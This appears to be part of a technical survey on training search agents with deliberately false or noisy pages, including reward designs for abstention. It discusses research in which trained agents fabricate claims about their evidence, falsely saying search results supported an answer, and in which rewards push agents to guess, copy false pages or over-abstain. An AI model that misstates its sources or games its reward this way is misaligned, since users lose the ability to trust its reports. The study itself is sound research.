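Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, try to calculate the labels from agreement between pages, without any training. A program turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the squared distance d between each pair. For page i and two others, j and k, the estimated distance from the truth is

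e_i = ½(d_ij + d_ik − d_jk)

and the page's credibility is 1/e_i. The method assumes that the truth lies close to most of the pages.

Two travel pages that copy each other violate that assumption. Suppose the distance between them is 0.2, and each is 1.0 from the Velmouth archive's record. The estimate for each travel page is ½(0.2 + 1.0 − 1.0) = 0.1, which gives a credibility of 10. The estimate for the archive's record is ½(1.0 + 1.0 − 0.2) = 0.9, which gives a credibility of 1.1, so each travel page gets nine times the credibility of the record that settles the question.

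Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half the pages are unreliable, but argue that this is rare in practice. The method usually helps on ordinary retrieved pages. Mistral 7B rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on HotpotQA, though Gemma 7B fell from 26.6% to 22.6% with the same version of the method. Using the method's scores as training labels would teach an agent to agree with the majority of pages, which would make it vulnerable to echoes.

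### Several faults at once

In RAMDocs, the test set that accompanies *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, two pages can disagree and both be correct, whereas all the sets above are built on the assumption that at least one must be wrong. For example, a question about when Michael Jordan was born has two correct answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. A page that gives 1998 for the basketball player is false.

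The set has 500 questions, each with one to three correct answers and one to three pages supporting each answer. The researchers also give each question up to two false pages, made by replacing a correct answer with a false one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality pages. The average question comes with 5.53 pages, of which 3.84 support a correct answer. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and none of the false ones.

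Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) did this on 32.6% of questions when it read all the pages together. Another method, MADAM-RAG, gives each page to a separate copy of the model. Each copy answers from its own page, another call to the model summarises the answers, and the copies may then revise theirs, for up to three rounds. This keeps a correct answer from getting lost when it appears on only one page. MADAM-RAG raised Llama's score to 34.4%, or nine more questions out of 500. On FaithEval, a test with conflicting pages but one correct answer, the improvement was much larger, from 27.3% to 43.1%.

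Debate may help less on RAMDocs because a page with a swapped answer gives the models little to argue about. If one page gives a player's birth year as 1963 and another gives it as 1998 in a similar sentence, neither offers a better argument. A model can still choose correctly if it learned the year in training or detects an error left by the swap, but otherwise it needs information about where the pages came from.

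RAMDocs is a test set, but it is also relevant to training. An agent trained only on questions with one right answer may learn to treat every disagreement between pages as a sign that one of them is false, and so discard the correct page about the professor.

### Which cues models already follow

Before adding cues to a training set, it helps to know which ones models already use. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web passages on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one passage arguing "yes" and one arguing "no", and recorded which answer the model gave. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

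A passage's relevance to the question affected its win rate much more than its style did. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or lowered it slightly. Models' own ratings of how convincing a passage was had little to do with how often it won.

If this still holds, a false page that matches the question more closely than a true one has an advantage unrelated to evidence. However, Wan and colleagues tested old models, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, and left out web addresses and publication dates, so their experiment can't show how a model would judge a page whose source it could see.

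More recent experiments do show models the source. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) gave screenshots of news pages to seven models that can read images, and changed one feature at a time. In some cases, the news brand or web domain affected the credibility score more than whether the article was well sourced or full of warning signs. The author's name, a quoted authority and the page's design had no significant effect, with two isolated exceptions. Models may be drawing on what they remember about particular outlets, which won't help them judge one they have never seen.

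Schuster and colleagues, who avoided that problem by inventing the sources, also worked out why repetition could overturn a model's preference between them. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it. In a test that set a government source against social media accounts, showing the same claim twice moved the models' preference by 33.9 points when it came from two accounts and by 30.0 points when it came from one. Showing the claim once, with both accounts named above it, moved the preference by only 6.2 points.

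Having a model choose between two sources doesn't show whether it gave some weight to the one it rejected. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures partial influence with numerical estimates. If the archive puts the railway's cost at £30,000 and the other sources average £20,000, a model that answers £22,000 has moved a fifth of the way towards the archive and scores 0.2. Such a score shows only what influences a model, and *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) cautions that sensitivity to cues does not guarantee trustworthy judgment.

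### Training with named sources

Schuster and colleagues also built a training set that names its sources. It has 1,500 pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations, each attributed to an invented newspaper or person. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to give the same answer whether or not a claim was repeated. The training compares it with a frozen copy of itself:

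loss = 0.2 × (difference from the copy, nothing repeated) + 0.8 × (difference between the model with repetition and the copy without it)

The first part preserves the model's original preferences, and the second penalises it for letting repetition change them.

The model was tested on new claims attributed to government bodies and social media accounts, two types of source absent from training. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a claim from a government source conflicted with an unattributed one, while keeping 72.5% of the original preference for the government. So a model can learn a rule about sources and apply it to types of source it didn't train on.

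This training doesn't show whether the rule is a good one, because the claims are fictional and equally plausible, neither side is true, and the target is what the model preferred before. A model that started out trusting newspapers too much would still do so. Training a model to be discerning requires sources that differ in how often they are right, and a reward for noticing the difference.

Suppose each training question has two possible answers and comes with two pages, one from an archive that is right 90% of the time and one from a blog that is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the pages disagree on 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of questions. The archive is right in 0.36 / 0.42 = 86% of those disagreements, so an agent that sees the source names can learn to follow the archive and earn the reward on 86% of them.

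If the names are removed and both pages are written in the same style, the agent can still look for contradictions, draw on its memory or search for a page that settles the matter. These are useful ways to check the claim. When they turn up nothing, the agent is right half the time whichever page it picks, and it can't learn from the reward that archives are more reliable than blogs. ZeroSearch's unattributed snippets put the agent in this position.

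The source names printed on the pages have to predict accuracy. If a simulator assigns names at random, following the archive gives the right answer half the time, and the agent learns to ignore the name. If the archive is always right, its name becomes another "high credibility" label, and the agent has no reason to check an archive, even though real archives are sometimes wrong.

### A checklist for building the set

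1. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one, and of a believable size. Schuster and colleagues kept many of their altered numbers within 20% of the original and removed absurd results by hand, such as a child with a spouse. Then correct whatever depends on the answer. If the railway opens in 1901, work can't have begun in 1891 and taken three years.

2. Match length, style and relevance, and measure all three. The pages that GPT-4 wrote for Hong and colleagues were about 16% longer than the swapped ones, whereas *Brand-as-Memory* kept its paired articles within 8% of each other. Relevance needs matching because models already favour the page that fits the question best. Some stylistic cues will probably survive, so the set needs a separate test for them.

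3. Write a true counterpart for each false page, with the same model and the same prompt. If the simulator writes a breezy travel page that gives 1901, it should also write one that gives 1894. Breezy prose then predicts nothing, and an agent that distrusts all travel pages loses reward. EchoSpec applies this idea to repeated claims, with true and false versions worded alike.

4. Check that the false answer is really false. Hong and colleagues point out that a swap could replace Samuel Clemens with Mark Twain, his pen name. A list of aliases will catch that. It won't catch 1956 as a "false" birth year for Michael Jordan, so the check should also ask whether the answer fits another reading of the question. Every miss punishes the agent for being right.

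5. To teach judgment of sources, give each page a publisher, author and date, and decide in advance how often each kind of source is right. Use invented names so that the agent can't rely on what it remembers about real outlets, and keep some names out of training. An agent that has merely memorised which invented newspaper to trust will do no better than chance on the new ones.

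## How much bad material to add, and in what order

A trainer has to decide what share of the search results should be bad, how much good evidence to leave alongside them, and when in training to introduce the bad results. Published comparisons suggest that the share of bad results and the amount of good evidence both matter, but they give little support to the common advice to start with clean pages and add bad ones gradually. A more damaging mistake is to train on questions that the agent can't answer from anything it can find.

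### The share of bad results

An agent that sees too few bad pages gets no practice at coping with them. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-13B. One copy always read the top search result. Another read the top result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. The scores below are averages over three training runs:

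| Test set | Passage at test time | Trained on top results only | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Top result | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions | Unrelated | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Top result | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Unrelated | 37.5 | 41.6 |

Training on the mixture raised scores with unrelated passages and barely lowered them with good ones, using only 1,000 questions for the first test set and 500 for the second. With unrelated passages, the copy trained on the mixture scored about as well as a copy that trained and answered without any passages (34.1 and 42.2). It had apparently learned to ignore a useless passage and answer from memory, whereas a search agent that gets useless results should search again.

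If the share is too high, the agent has no reward to learn from. Group relative policy optimisation learns nothing from a question when every attempt at it earns the same reward. With five attempts, a reward of 1 or 0, and a probability p of answering correctly, the chance of a five-way tie is p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵:

| Chance of a correct answer | Chance that the question teaches nothing |
|---|---|
| 98% | 90% |
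| 90% | 59% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 2% | 90% |

Clean results can push an agent towards the top of this table, and consistently bad ones can push it towards the bottom. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, suggest that such ties may explain why a model scored lower on MuSiQue after training on questions it had originally failed in all eight tries (44.5) than after training on questions it had solved at least once (47.0).

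The share of bad results also determines how often a question is answerable. If noise is drawn independently for each search and the agent is allowed four searches, the chance that it never sees a useful set of results is about 6% at a noise rate of 0.5, 32% at 0.75 and 66% at 0.9. A trainer can prevent this by guaranteeing one useful set among the four.

Random draws also add luck to the comparison between attempts. Two attempts at the Velmouth question might send the same query, but one gets the archive's record and the other gets a page about cliff erosion. Training would then reward the first for luck. The trainer can reduce the luck by giving all five attempts the same sequence of results, such as a bad set followed by a useful one. Attempts that search twice then score higher than those that stop after one search, so the reward reflects what the agent did.

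The best number of unhelpful documents to add varies by task. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on questions accompanied by the right document and some unhelpful ones, called "distractors". The best number of distractors was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA, though their standard recipe used four.

### What to leave beside the bad pages

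*RAFT* also varies how often the right document is present. In some examples the model sees only distractors but must still produce the correct answer. The best share of examples containing the right document was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (2025) therefore tunes this share, choosing from six values between 0 and 1 by their loss on validation data. If the validation data contain only clean results, however, that loss does not measure how well each share prepares the model for bad ones.

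Removing the document that contains the answer forces the model to memorise the answer, which is the aim in *RAFT*. This makes sense for a company assistant that will always answer questions about the same manuals. But it rewards a search agent for answering without evidence, and the memorised answers won't help with new questions.

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, always keep the right passage. Their method, RAAT, prepares four versions of each question. One has the right passage alone, and the others add an irrelevant passage, an on-topic passage without the answer, or a passage with a false answer. RAAT measures the model's loss (how badly it predicts the right answer) on all four and trains mainly on the worst:

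loss = largest loss + 0.1 × (largest loss − smallest loss)²

If the four losses are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, the result is 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8² = 1.264. The first term is the largest loss, so the mix follows the model's current weaknesses. In practice, RAAT mostly picked the on-topic and false passages. The second term uses the gap between the largest and smallest losses to discourage the model from doing well on one version at the expense of another. RAAT also trains the model to identify which version it is reading.

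Fang and colleagues compared four ways of training Llama-2-7B, using F1 scores:

| Training | Right passage alone | False passage added | Average over all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 80.3 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 80.1 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| All four versions | 85.5 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| RAAT | 87.2 | 86.3 | 86.4 |

Most of the improvement came from including every version, and choosing the worst one added about two points. But training on all four versions also gives the model four examples per question. The model scored five points higher even when given only the right passage, so the extra training probably explains part of the gain. The false passages in both training and testing came from swapping an answer in a true passage, so the model may also have learned to spot swapped answers.

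Choosing the version with the largest loss works because every version contains the right passage. If a trainer added a version with no evidence, that version would often have the largest loss, and the method would keep choosing it even though the model could only guess the answer.

A search agent can meet good and bad evidence in the same list of results or in successive searches. It gets practice at comparing sources when a list includes both the Velmouth archive and the blog, and at checking a claim when the list has only the blog but another search can find the archive. EchoSpec varies the evidence at a larger scale by mixing versions of the corpus. ZeroSearch requests sets of snippets that are either all useful or all noisy, so its agents get little practice at comparing good and bad pages side by side.

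### Does the order matter?

Many trainers arrange examples from easy to difficult, which is called curriculum learning. *DACL-RAG* (2025) does this with augmented and rewritten documents. ZeroSearch compared its rising noise schedule with a fixed rate, but the two agents received different amounts of noise, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of order.

Huang and colleagues ran a better comparison. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning to answer from a list of passages and cite the ones it used. Every list contained all the right passages, and higher difficulty levels added more distractors. The scores below combine the accuracy of the answers and the citations:

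| Training order | Average level on MuSiQue | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 45.6 | 25.6 | 44.0 |
| Hardest level throughout | 20 | 69.8 | 46.2 | 72.3 |
| Rising evenly | 10.5 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 75.4 |
| Easiest level, then hardest | 10.5 | 74.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 |

Both curricula beat training at the hardest level throughout, but they also contained far fewer distractors. To test order alone, Huang and colleagues shuffled the evenly rising MuSiQue set. The score fell from 51.14 to 51.07, and from 66.89 to 66.53 with only the right passages at test time. The easy examples seem to have helped wherever they came in training.

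This is good evidence against a large effect of order in that setting, though Huang and colleagues report no repeated training runs and didn't try a decreasing order. Their model also didn't have to search, and none of its passages was deliberately false. An agent that still has to learn to call a search engine may be more sensitive to early noise. Format was a large part of what their model had to learn. When they rewarded only correct formatting, the easiest-then-hardest curriculum still reached 41.8 on MuSiQue, which accounts for more than half of the full improvement from 25.6 to 54.5.

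Order may matter more when the questions themselves get harder. In the *SearchGym* experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained an agent first on questions that follow a single chain of facts, then on questions that combine chains. It averaged 52.1, compared with 47.0 for an agent trained on all the types together. The largest gain was on GAIA, a set of research questions, where the staged agent answered nine more of the 103 correctly. The agent learns skills from the easy questions that it needs for the hard ones. It isn't obvious that reading one distractor prepares an agent in the same way for reading twenty.

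### Noise in the documents and noise in the reward

Zhang and colleagues argue against noisy training. They had a language model write about 3,600 documents on invented people, places and organisations, and built over 41,000 questions from the links between them. For each link, they ran 15 search queries and kept the link only if at least five of them found the target document, which makes it likely that the agent can find each step of the answer. The set cost about $50 to generate.

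Agents trained this way do well on the live web. A 7-billion-parameter SearchGym agent scored 49% on xbench-DeepSearch, another set of research questions, compared with 32% for an existing agent trained on the live web. It also used fewer searches per question (3.7 against 5.9). So an agent can become good at ordinary web search without practising on deliberately bad pages. The comparison doesn't prove that the clean corpus made the difference, because the other agent was a released model with its own training data, and the SearchGym agent was also trained for 200 steps on Wikipedia. The tests also didn't measure how the agent handles planted false claims.

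They object mainly to errors in the reward. They had a language model audit the questions used to train *Search-R1*, and it flagged 20.64% as defective. The largest group, 12.75% of all the questions, had answers that change over time. One reference answer, for example, listed India as the world's seventh-largest economy, while the audit listed it as fourth. Such questions do less harm if the agent searches a snapshot from the same period as the reference answers, so the share that corrupted the reward may be lower than 20.64%.

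A bad document and a bad reward have different effects. In the Velmouth example:

| What the agent can find | Reference answer | Behaviour that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A blog giving 1901, with the archive's record a search away | 1894 | Checking the blog |
| A visitor guide with no date, with the record a search away | 1894 | Searching again |
| No page with the opening year | 1894 | Guessing or remembering |
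| The archive's record giving 1894 | 1901, by mistake | Ignoring the best evidence |

The documents are bad in the first two rows, but the reward still favours the right behaviour, whereas in the last two it penalises an agent for following the evidence. Suppose no page gives the opening year, and four attempts abstain and score 0 while a fifth guesses 1894 and scores 1. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the guess gets an advantage of +2 and each abstention gets −0.5.

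*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Of its 9,000 training questions, 3,321 needed documents that were missing from the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot. An agent trained with *Search-R1*'s method failed every attempt at 1,624 of these and got every attempt right at 831. Neither group affected training, because all attempts at a given question scored the same. On the remaining 866, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced the successes, which were probably lucky guesses from memory.

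Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents. Across four training methods, agents trained on the original snapshot scored 2 to 6 points lower than agents trained on the completed one, a larger gap than the differences between the methods. When the researchers removed the 3,321 questions from training, the gap shrank to about a point or less, in either direction. Completing the snapshot had also made those questions usable, so part of the original gap may come from the extra practice they provided.

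These results mean that a trainer should check for the right evidence before adding deliberately bad pages. They don't count against adding such pages when the question remains answerable. A case in either of the first two rows of the table becomes a case in the third if the agent runs out of searches before it reaches the archive.

### A test that would isolate order

A fair test of order would train copies of the same agent on the same questions with these noise rates:

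| Run | Noise rate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | ZeroSearch's curve from 0 to 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Constant | 0.29 throughout | 0.29 |
| Falling | The rising run's rates in reverse | 0.29 |
| Clean | 0 throughout | 0 |

Two runs with the same average rate of bad results can still deliver different totals. If agents search more often late in training, a run whose rate rises will deliver more bad results than one whose rate falls. The trainer should therefore count the bad result sets each agent reads and adjust the rates until the totals match. The learning rate should also stay constant, because otherwise bad results at one end of the run would have more influence than those at the other.

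The last pages an agent reads in training could also affect its score, because the rising run ends on bad results and the falling run ends on clean ones. Finishing all four runs with the same short phase of clean training would reduce this effect. The trainer should then test every agent on ordinary and bad results.

Each run needs several random seeds. In Yoran and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.1 to 1.8 points on the test sets that matched the training data, and reached 4.8 on one that didn't. If the standard deviation were 1 point here, each run would need about five seeds to detect a gap of 1.9 points, which is about the size of ZeroSearch's largest reported gain from its schedule, and about 16 to detect a gap of 1 point. With five seeds for each of the four runs, or 20 in total, the simulator would cost between $354 and $1,416 at ZeroSearch's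 prices, plus the cost of training the agents.

If the rising run beats both the constant and falling runs, the order in which bad pages are added matters. If the three tie but beat the clean run on degraded results, the bad pages help and the trainer can use the simplest schedule. If the clean run does just as well on degraded results, training on bad pages was unnecessary.

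## What the reward teaches when the documents are bad

A search agent trained on false pages can learn to look for a better page, answer from memory, guess or give up. Training reinforces whichever of its attempts scored best, so what it learns depends on the reward as well as the pages. An exact-match reward can encourage the agent to ignore bad search results, and it gives the agent no credit for admitting that it doesn't know.

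### When memory beats search

A simplified model, not taken from any of the papers, shows when an agent earns more reward by ignoring the search results. Suppose a page gives a false answer with probability n and the right one otherwise, and the agent can't tell which. The agent's memory is right with probability a. Copying the page earns an average reward of 1 − n and answering from memory earns a, so answering from memory is better when n exceeds 1 − a.

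If the agent answers correctly from memory 30% of the time, as it might on questions about obscure places, copying answers from the search results earns more reward than relying on memory until 70% of the pages are false. If it is right 90% of the time, memory earns more once over 10% of the pages are false. The same share of false pages can therefore be harmless on obscure questions but teach the agent to ignore search on familiar ones.

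An agent that can spot some false pages has more reason to read. Suppose a share n of pages is false, and the agent's accuracy from memory is a. If it detects a share s of the false pages, answers from memory when it does, and never rejects a true page, its average reward from reading is 1 − n + nsa. This is better than relying on memory alone when n is below (1 − a)/(1 − sa). Detecting half the false pages raises that limit from 70% to 82% when a is 0.3, and from 10% to 18% when a is 0.9. However, the agent has to learn to detect false pages, whereas it can answer from memory from the start.

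The trainer can estimate a by testing the model on the training questions with search switched off. An average may mislead, though, because a model's confidence often gives some indication of which questions it can answer from memory. On those questions a is close to 1, and even a few false pages make answering from memory more reliable than using the search results.

### Recording where an answer came from

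Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing that case in *SOAR*. They corrupted 5% of an agent's training samples, choosing questions on little-known subjects that the model could already answer from memory. For each, they replaced the correct evidence with misleading text. The agent received the full reward for ignoring the text and none for believing it.

They measured the effect on evidence fabrication, their term for reasoning that doesn't rest on the information in front of the agent. In one example, the Search-R1 agent looked up where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. The results gave the date and described the later ceremonies but never named the place. The agent wrote that it knew from the search results that the answer was Paris. Paris was correct, so exact match would have rewarded the false statement about the source along with the answer.

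| Agent | Fabrication, normal training | Fabrication, corrupted training | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08% | 18.23% | 2.15 |
| IKEA, trained to balance memory and search | 13.19% | 14.98% | 1.79 |
| SOAR | 4.05% | 4.38% | 0.33 |

Unlike the other agents, SOAR keeps memory and search results apart. Each time the agent sends a query, the program also asks the model to list what it remembers about that query. The model doesn't see its earlier reasoning when it does this, which should stop it from listing whatever would complete its argument. The program then shows the agent the memory list, labelled "internal", and the search results, labelled "external". Before it answers, the agent must name the one it used.

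The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.2 for following the format and 0.1 if the answer appears in the source the agent named. A correct answer in the right format therefore earns 1.3 with the right label and 1.2 with the wrong one. Huang and colleagues argue that the labels make it easier to credit the right source during training. However, the 0.1 bonus rewards accurate labelling even when the agent's judgment is poor, so an agent that copies 1901 from the Velmouth blog and labels it "external" also earns it.

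The increases are small. Search-R1 fabricated about two more answers per hundred, and Huang and colleagues don't report how much the rate varies between training runs. SOAR also started from a much lower rate. In relative terms, fabrication rose by 13% for Search-R1, 14% for IKEA and 8% for SOAR, so the contrast between SOAR and the other two is weaker than the percentage-point increases suggest.

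The judge was a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. People who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with 197, so careless judging is probably not the main problem. The greater concern is that the judge may have counted the model's own recollections as evidence. Its instructions were to check the reasoning against a marked block of information, and in SOAR's format that block contains the recollections as well as the search results. Unless Huang and colleagues removed the recollections before judging, an answer from memory would count as grounded for SOAR and as fabricated for Search-R1. The separate lists, without the source bonus, cut fabrication from 16.08% to 6.75%, as one would expect if some of the improvement came from this difference in what counted as grounded.

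Accuracy also fell, by 3.9 points for Search-R1 and 1.9 for SOAR, which seems a lot for corruption in one training sample out of twenty. These results can't show that the agents that fabricated more also lost more accuracy, because the accuracy scores match those of the 7-billion-parameter agents, while the fabrication rates match those of the 3-billion-parameter ones.

Training with the same misleading text would have rewarded the model for searching again on questions it couldn't answer from memory, if one more search would have found a good page.

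### Why exact match erodes abstention

Exact match and ZeroSearch's F1 reward both score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition mathematics and measured how often they declined to answer questions. On a set of word problems that lacked the information needed to solve them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also declined less often after training, on both factual and mathematical questions.

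These models didn't search, but search agents also abstain less after training. *EchoSpec* reports that, on questions whose decisive evidence had been deleted, *Search-R1*'s training method cut a model's abstention rate from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps.

One remedy is to include questions for which "I don't know" is the right answer. Shi and colleagues had a language model, o3-mini, make problems unsolvable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. They replaced 10% of the training set with these problems and gave a reward of 1 for declining them. On solvable problems, declining still earned 0. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

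| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable word problems, declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, declined | 9% | 99% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), correct | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500, correct | 72% | 72% |
| AMC 2023 (competition problems), correct | 57% | 50% |

Shi and colleagues take the factual result as evidence that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. It might instead have learned to decline most questions that aren't about mathematics. All five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so the results can't rule this out.

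Making questions unanswerable also takes care. Two of the researchers checked a sample of problems that o3-mini had edited for this purpose, and judged about 87% of the edits correct. If one of the incorrectly edited problems still has a solution, the reward penalizes the model for finding it.

Adding unanswerable questions worked much less predictably for search agents. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia, with up to 30% of the training questions unanswerable. When they began reinforcement learning directly, the 30% share led the agent to abstain on 52.2% of ordinary test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. When they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, the agent abstained on only 1.8% at the same share. The fine-tuned agent almost never abstained before reinforcement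 learning, which may have left little abstention to reinforce.

### Paying for abstention

The other obvious remedy is to reward abstaining on any question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns r. Answering then has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds r. With r at 0.05, the agent should answer whenever that chance is better than one in twenty. But when Zhang and colleagues began reinforcement learning directly with this reward, the agent abstained 99.9% of the time and got nothing right.

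Their own method, AWA-RL, sets the reward separately for each question. It first measures p, the share of attempts that an earlier version of the agent answers correctly. It raises any p below 0.05 to 0.05, then sets the base reward for abstaining at

1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lower values make abstaining less attractive. With γ at 0.2, the rewards are:

| Earlier success rate, p | Reward for abstaining | Better choice if the agent's chance is still p |
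|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | Abstain |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | Answer, narrowly |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | Answer |

During training, AWA-RL then lowers the reward, to a minimum of −1, if the agent abstains more often than the success rates predict, and raises it if the agent abstains too rarely.

These are the results for the agent that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned first, averaged over three sets of questions that require several linked facts:

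| Reward for abstaining | Correct, all questions | Abstained | Correct, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |

With γ at 0.2, AWA-RL loses 2.3 points of overall accuracy but gains 10.3 points on the questions it answers, which is clearly better than a fixed reward of 0.2. The more cautious settings are harder to rank, because AWA-RL with γ at 0.5 gets more questions right than a fixed reward of 0.4 but is slightly less reliable when it answers.

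The success rate p measures how the earlier agent performed, and it can be low for several reasons. Suppose the earlier agent always believed the Velmouth blog and answered 1901. Its success rate is 0, so the AWA-RL reward for abstaining is 0.45, the same as if no page gave the opening year. A correct answer still gets a higher reward. But if none of the agent's attempts reaches the archive, the highest-scoring attempts are those in which it abstains. Training then teaches the agent to abstain on a question that one more search would have settled.

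The released AWA-RL agent did poorly in an outside test. *EchoSpec* reports that it never explicitly abstained on one set of questions with the decisive evidence deleted. In 59.6% of cases, it requested a fifth search when the test allowed only four. Zhang and colleagues had trained it with up to 20 turns, so the limit put it at a disadvantage, but it still abstained less than 1% of the time when allowed eight searches. It also abstained on at most about 1% of ordinary questions, far below the 19.2% in the original results, so the released version or the way the testers ran it may differ from the original experiment.

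### Charging for wrong answers

*EchoSpec* sets the price of a wrong answer directly. On an answerable question, once the agent has found the primary evidence, a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the agent is right with probability p, answering has an expected reward of

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ

This is above 0, the reward for abstaining, only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The last column below shows the expected reward for a guess with a 20% chance of being right:

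| λ | Answer if p exceeds | Expected reward for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.60 |

When the penalty λ is 0, the reward is exact match. A trainer who wants the agent to answer only when its confidence is above t can set λ to t/(1 − t). For a 90% threshold, λ is 9.

Penalizing wrong answers is equivalent to giving a fixed reward for abstaining. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, r for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting r from all three and dividing by 1 − r gives 1, 0 and −r/(1 − r). A fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining is therefore equivalent to a penalty of about 0.053 for a wrong answer.

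A penalty can make an agent more cautious, but it doesn't make the agent's confidence accurate. In the example of the eight travel pages, an agent that treats the copies as independent gives 1901 a 74% chance, so it would answer 1901 even with λ at 1. Only a penalty above about 2.85 would make it abstain, but a penalty that high would also make it abstain when it had well-founded 70% confidence in the right answer.

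### How GRPO cancels the penalty

When group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) calculates an attempt's advantage, dividing by the group's standard deviation can remove λ altogether.

Suppose an agent attempts a question six times, abstaining twice and answering wrongly four times. The rewards are 0, 0 and four of −λ. Their mean is −2λ/3 and their standard deviation is 0.471λ. Each abstention gets an advantage of (2λ/3)/0.471λ = +1.41, and each wrong answer gets (−λ/3)/0.471λ = −0.71. Both the top and the bottom of each fraction contain λ, so it cancels:

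| λ | Mean subtracted only: abstain / wrong | Also divided by standard deviation: abstain / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.067 / −0.033 | +1.41 / −0.71 |
| 1 | +0.67 / −0.33 | +1.41 / −0.71 |

A penalty of 0.001 would give the same +1.41. Only at exactly 0 do the six attempts tie and teach nothing.

*EchoSpec* proves that λ has no effect in any group that contains abstentions and wrong answers but no right ones. If one of the four answers in a group is right, each abstention gets −0.29 when λ is 0.1 and +0.45 when λ is 1.

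On hard questions, however, groups with no right answer are common. If λ is 0.1 and each answer has a 10% chance of being right, answering is very slightly better than abstaining, because the threshold is 9%. But in a group with two abstentions and four answers, all four answers are wrong 66% of the time, and each abstention then gets +1.41. Averaged over every possible outcome, an abstention gets about +0.81, so training pushes the agent strongly towards abstaining even though answering is slightly better. In groups like this, training favours abstention until the chance of a right answer reaches about 29%, and the agent may stop trying before then.

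This matches what happened in training. With λ at 0.1 and the usual division, the *EchoSpec* agents were abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. The cancellation may also explain why Zhang and colleagues' reward of 0.05 had such a large effect, since in a group with no right answers, a reward of 0.05 has the same effect under GRPO as a reward of 0.9.

AWA-RL also divides by the standard deviation, so in those groups the size of its per-question rewards cancels too, but their sign remains. If the agent abstains too often, AWA-RL's adjustment can push the reward for abstaining below 0, which gives abstentions a negative advantage. For the question with p at 0.25, if the expected abstention rate is 20%, the reward turns negative once the agent abstains on more than about 36% of attempts. This negative advantage is probably a large part of why AWA-RL avoids the collapse.

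The same division can magnify SOAR's 0.1 bonus for repeating what the named source says. Suppose five attempts are all wrong but correctly formatted, and three of them repeat their source. Those three get a reward of 0.3 each, and the other two get 0.2. After the usual division, these become +0.82 and −1.22. Training can therefore favour copying the false page when every attempt fails.

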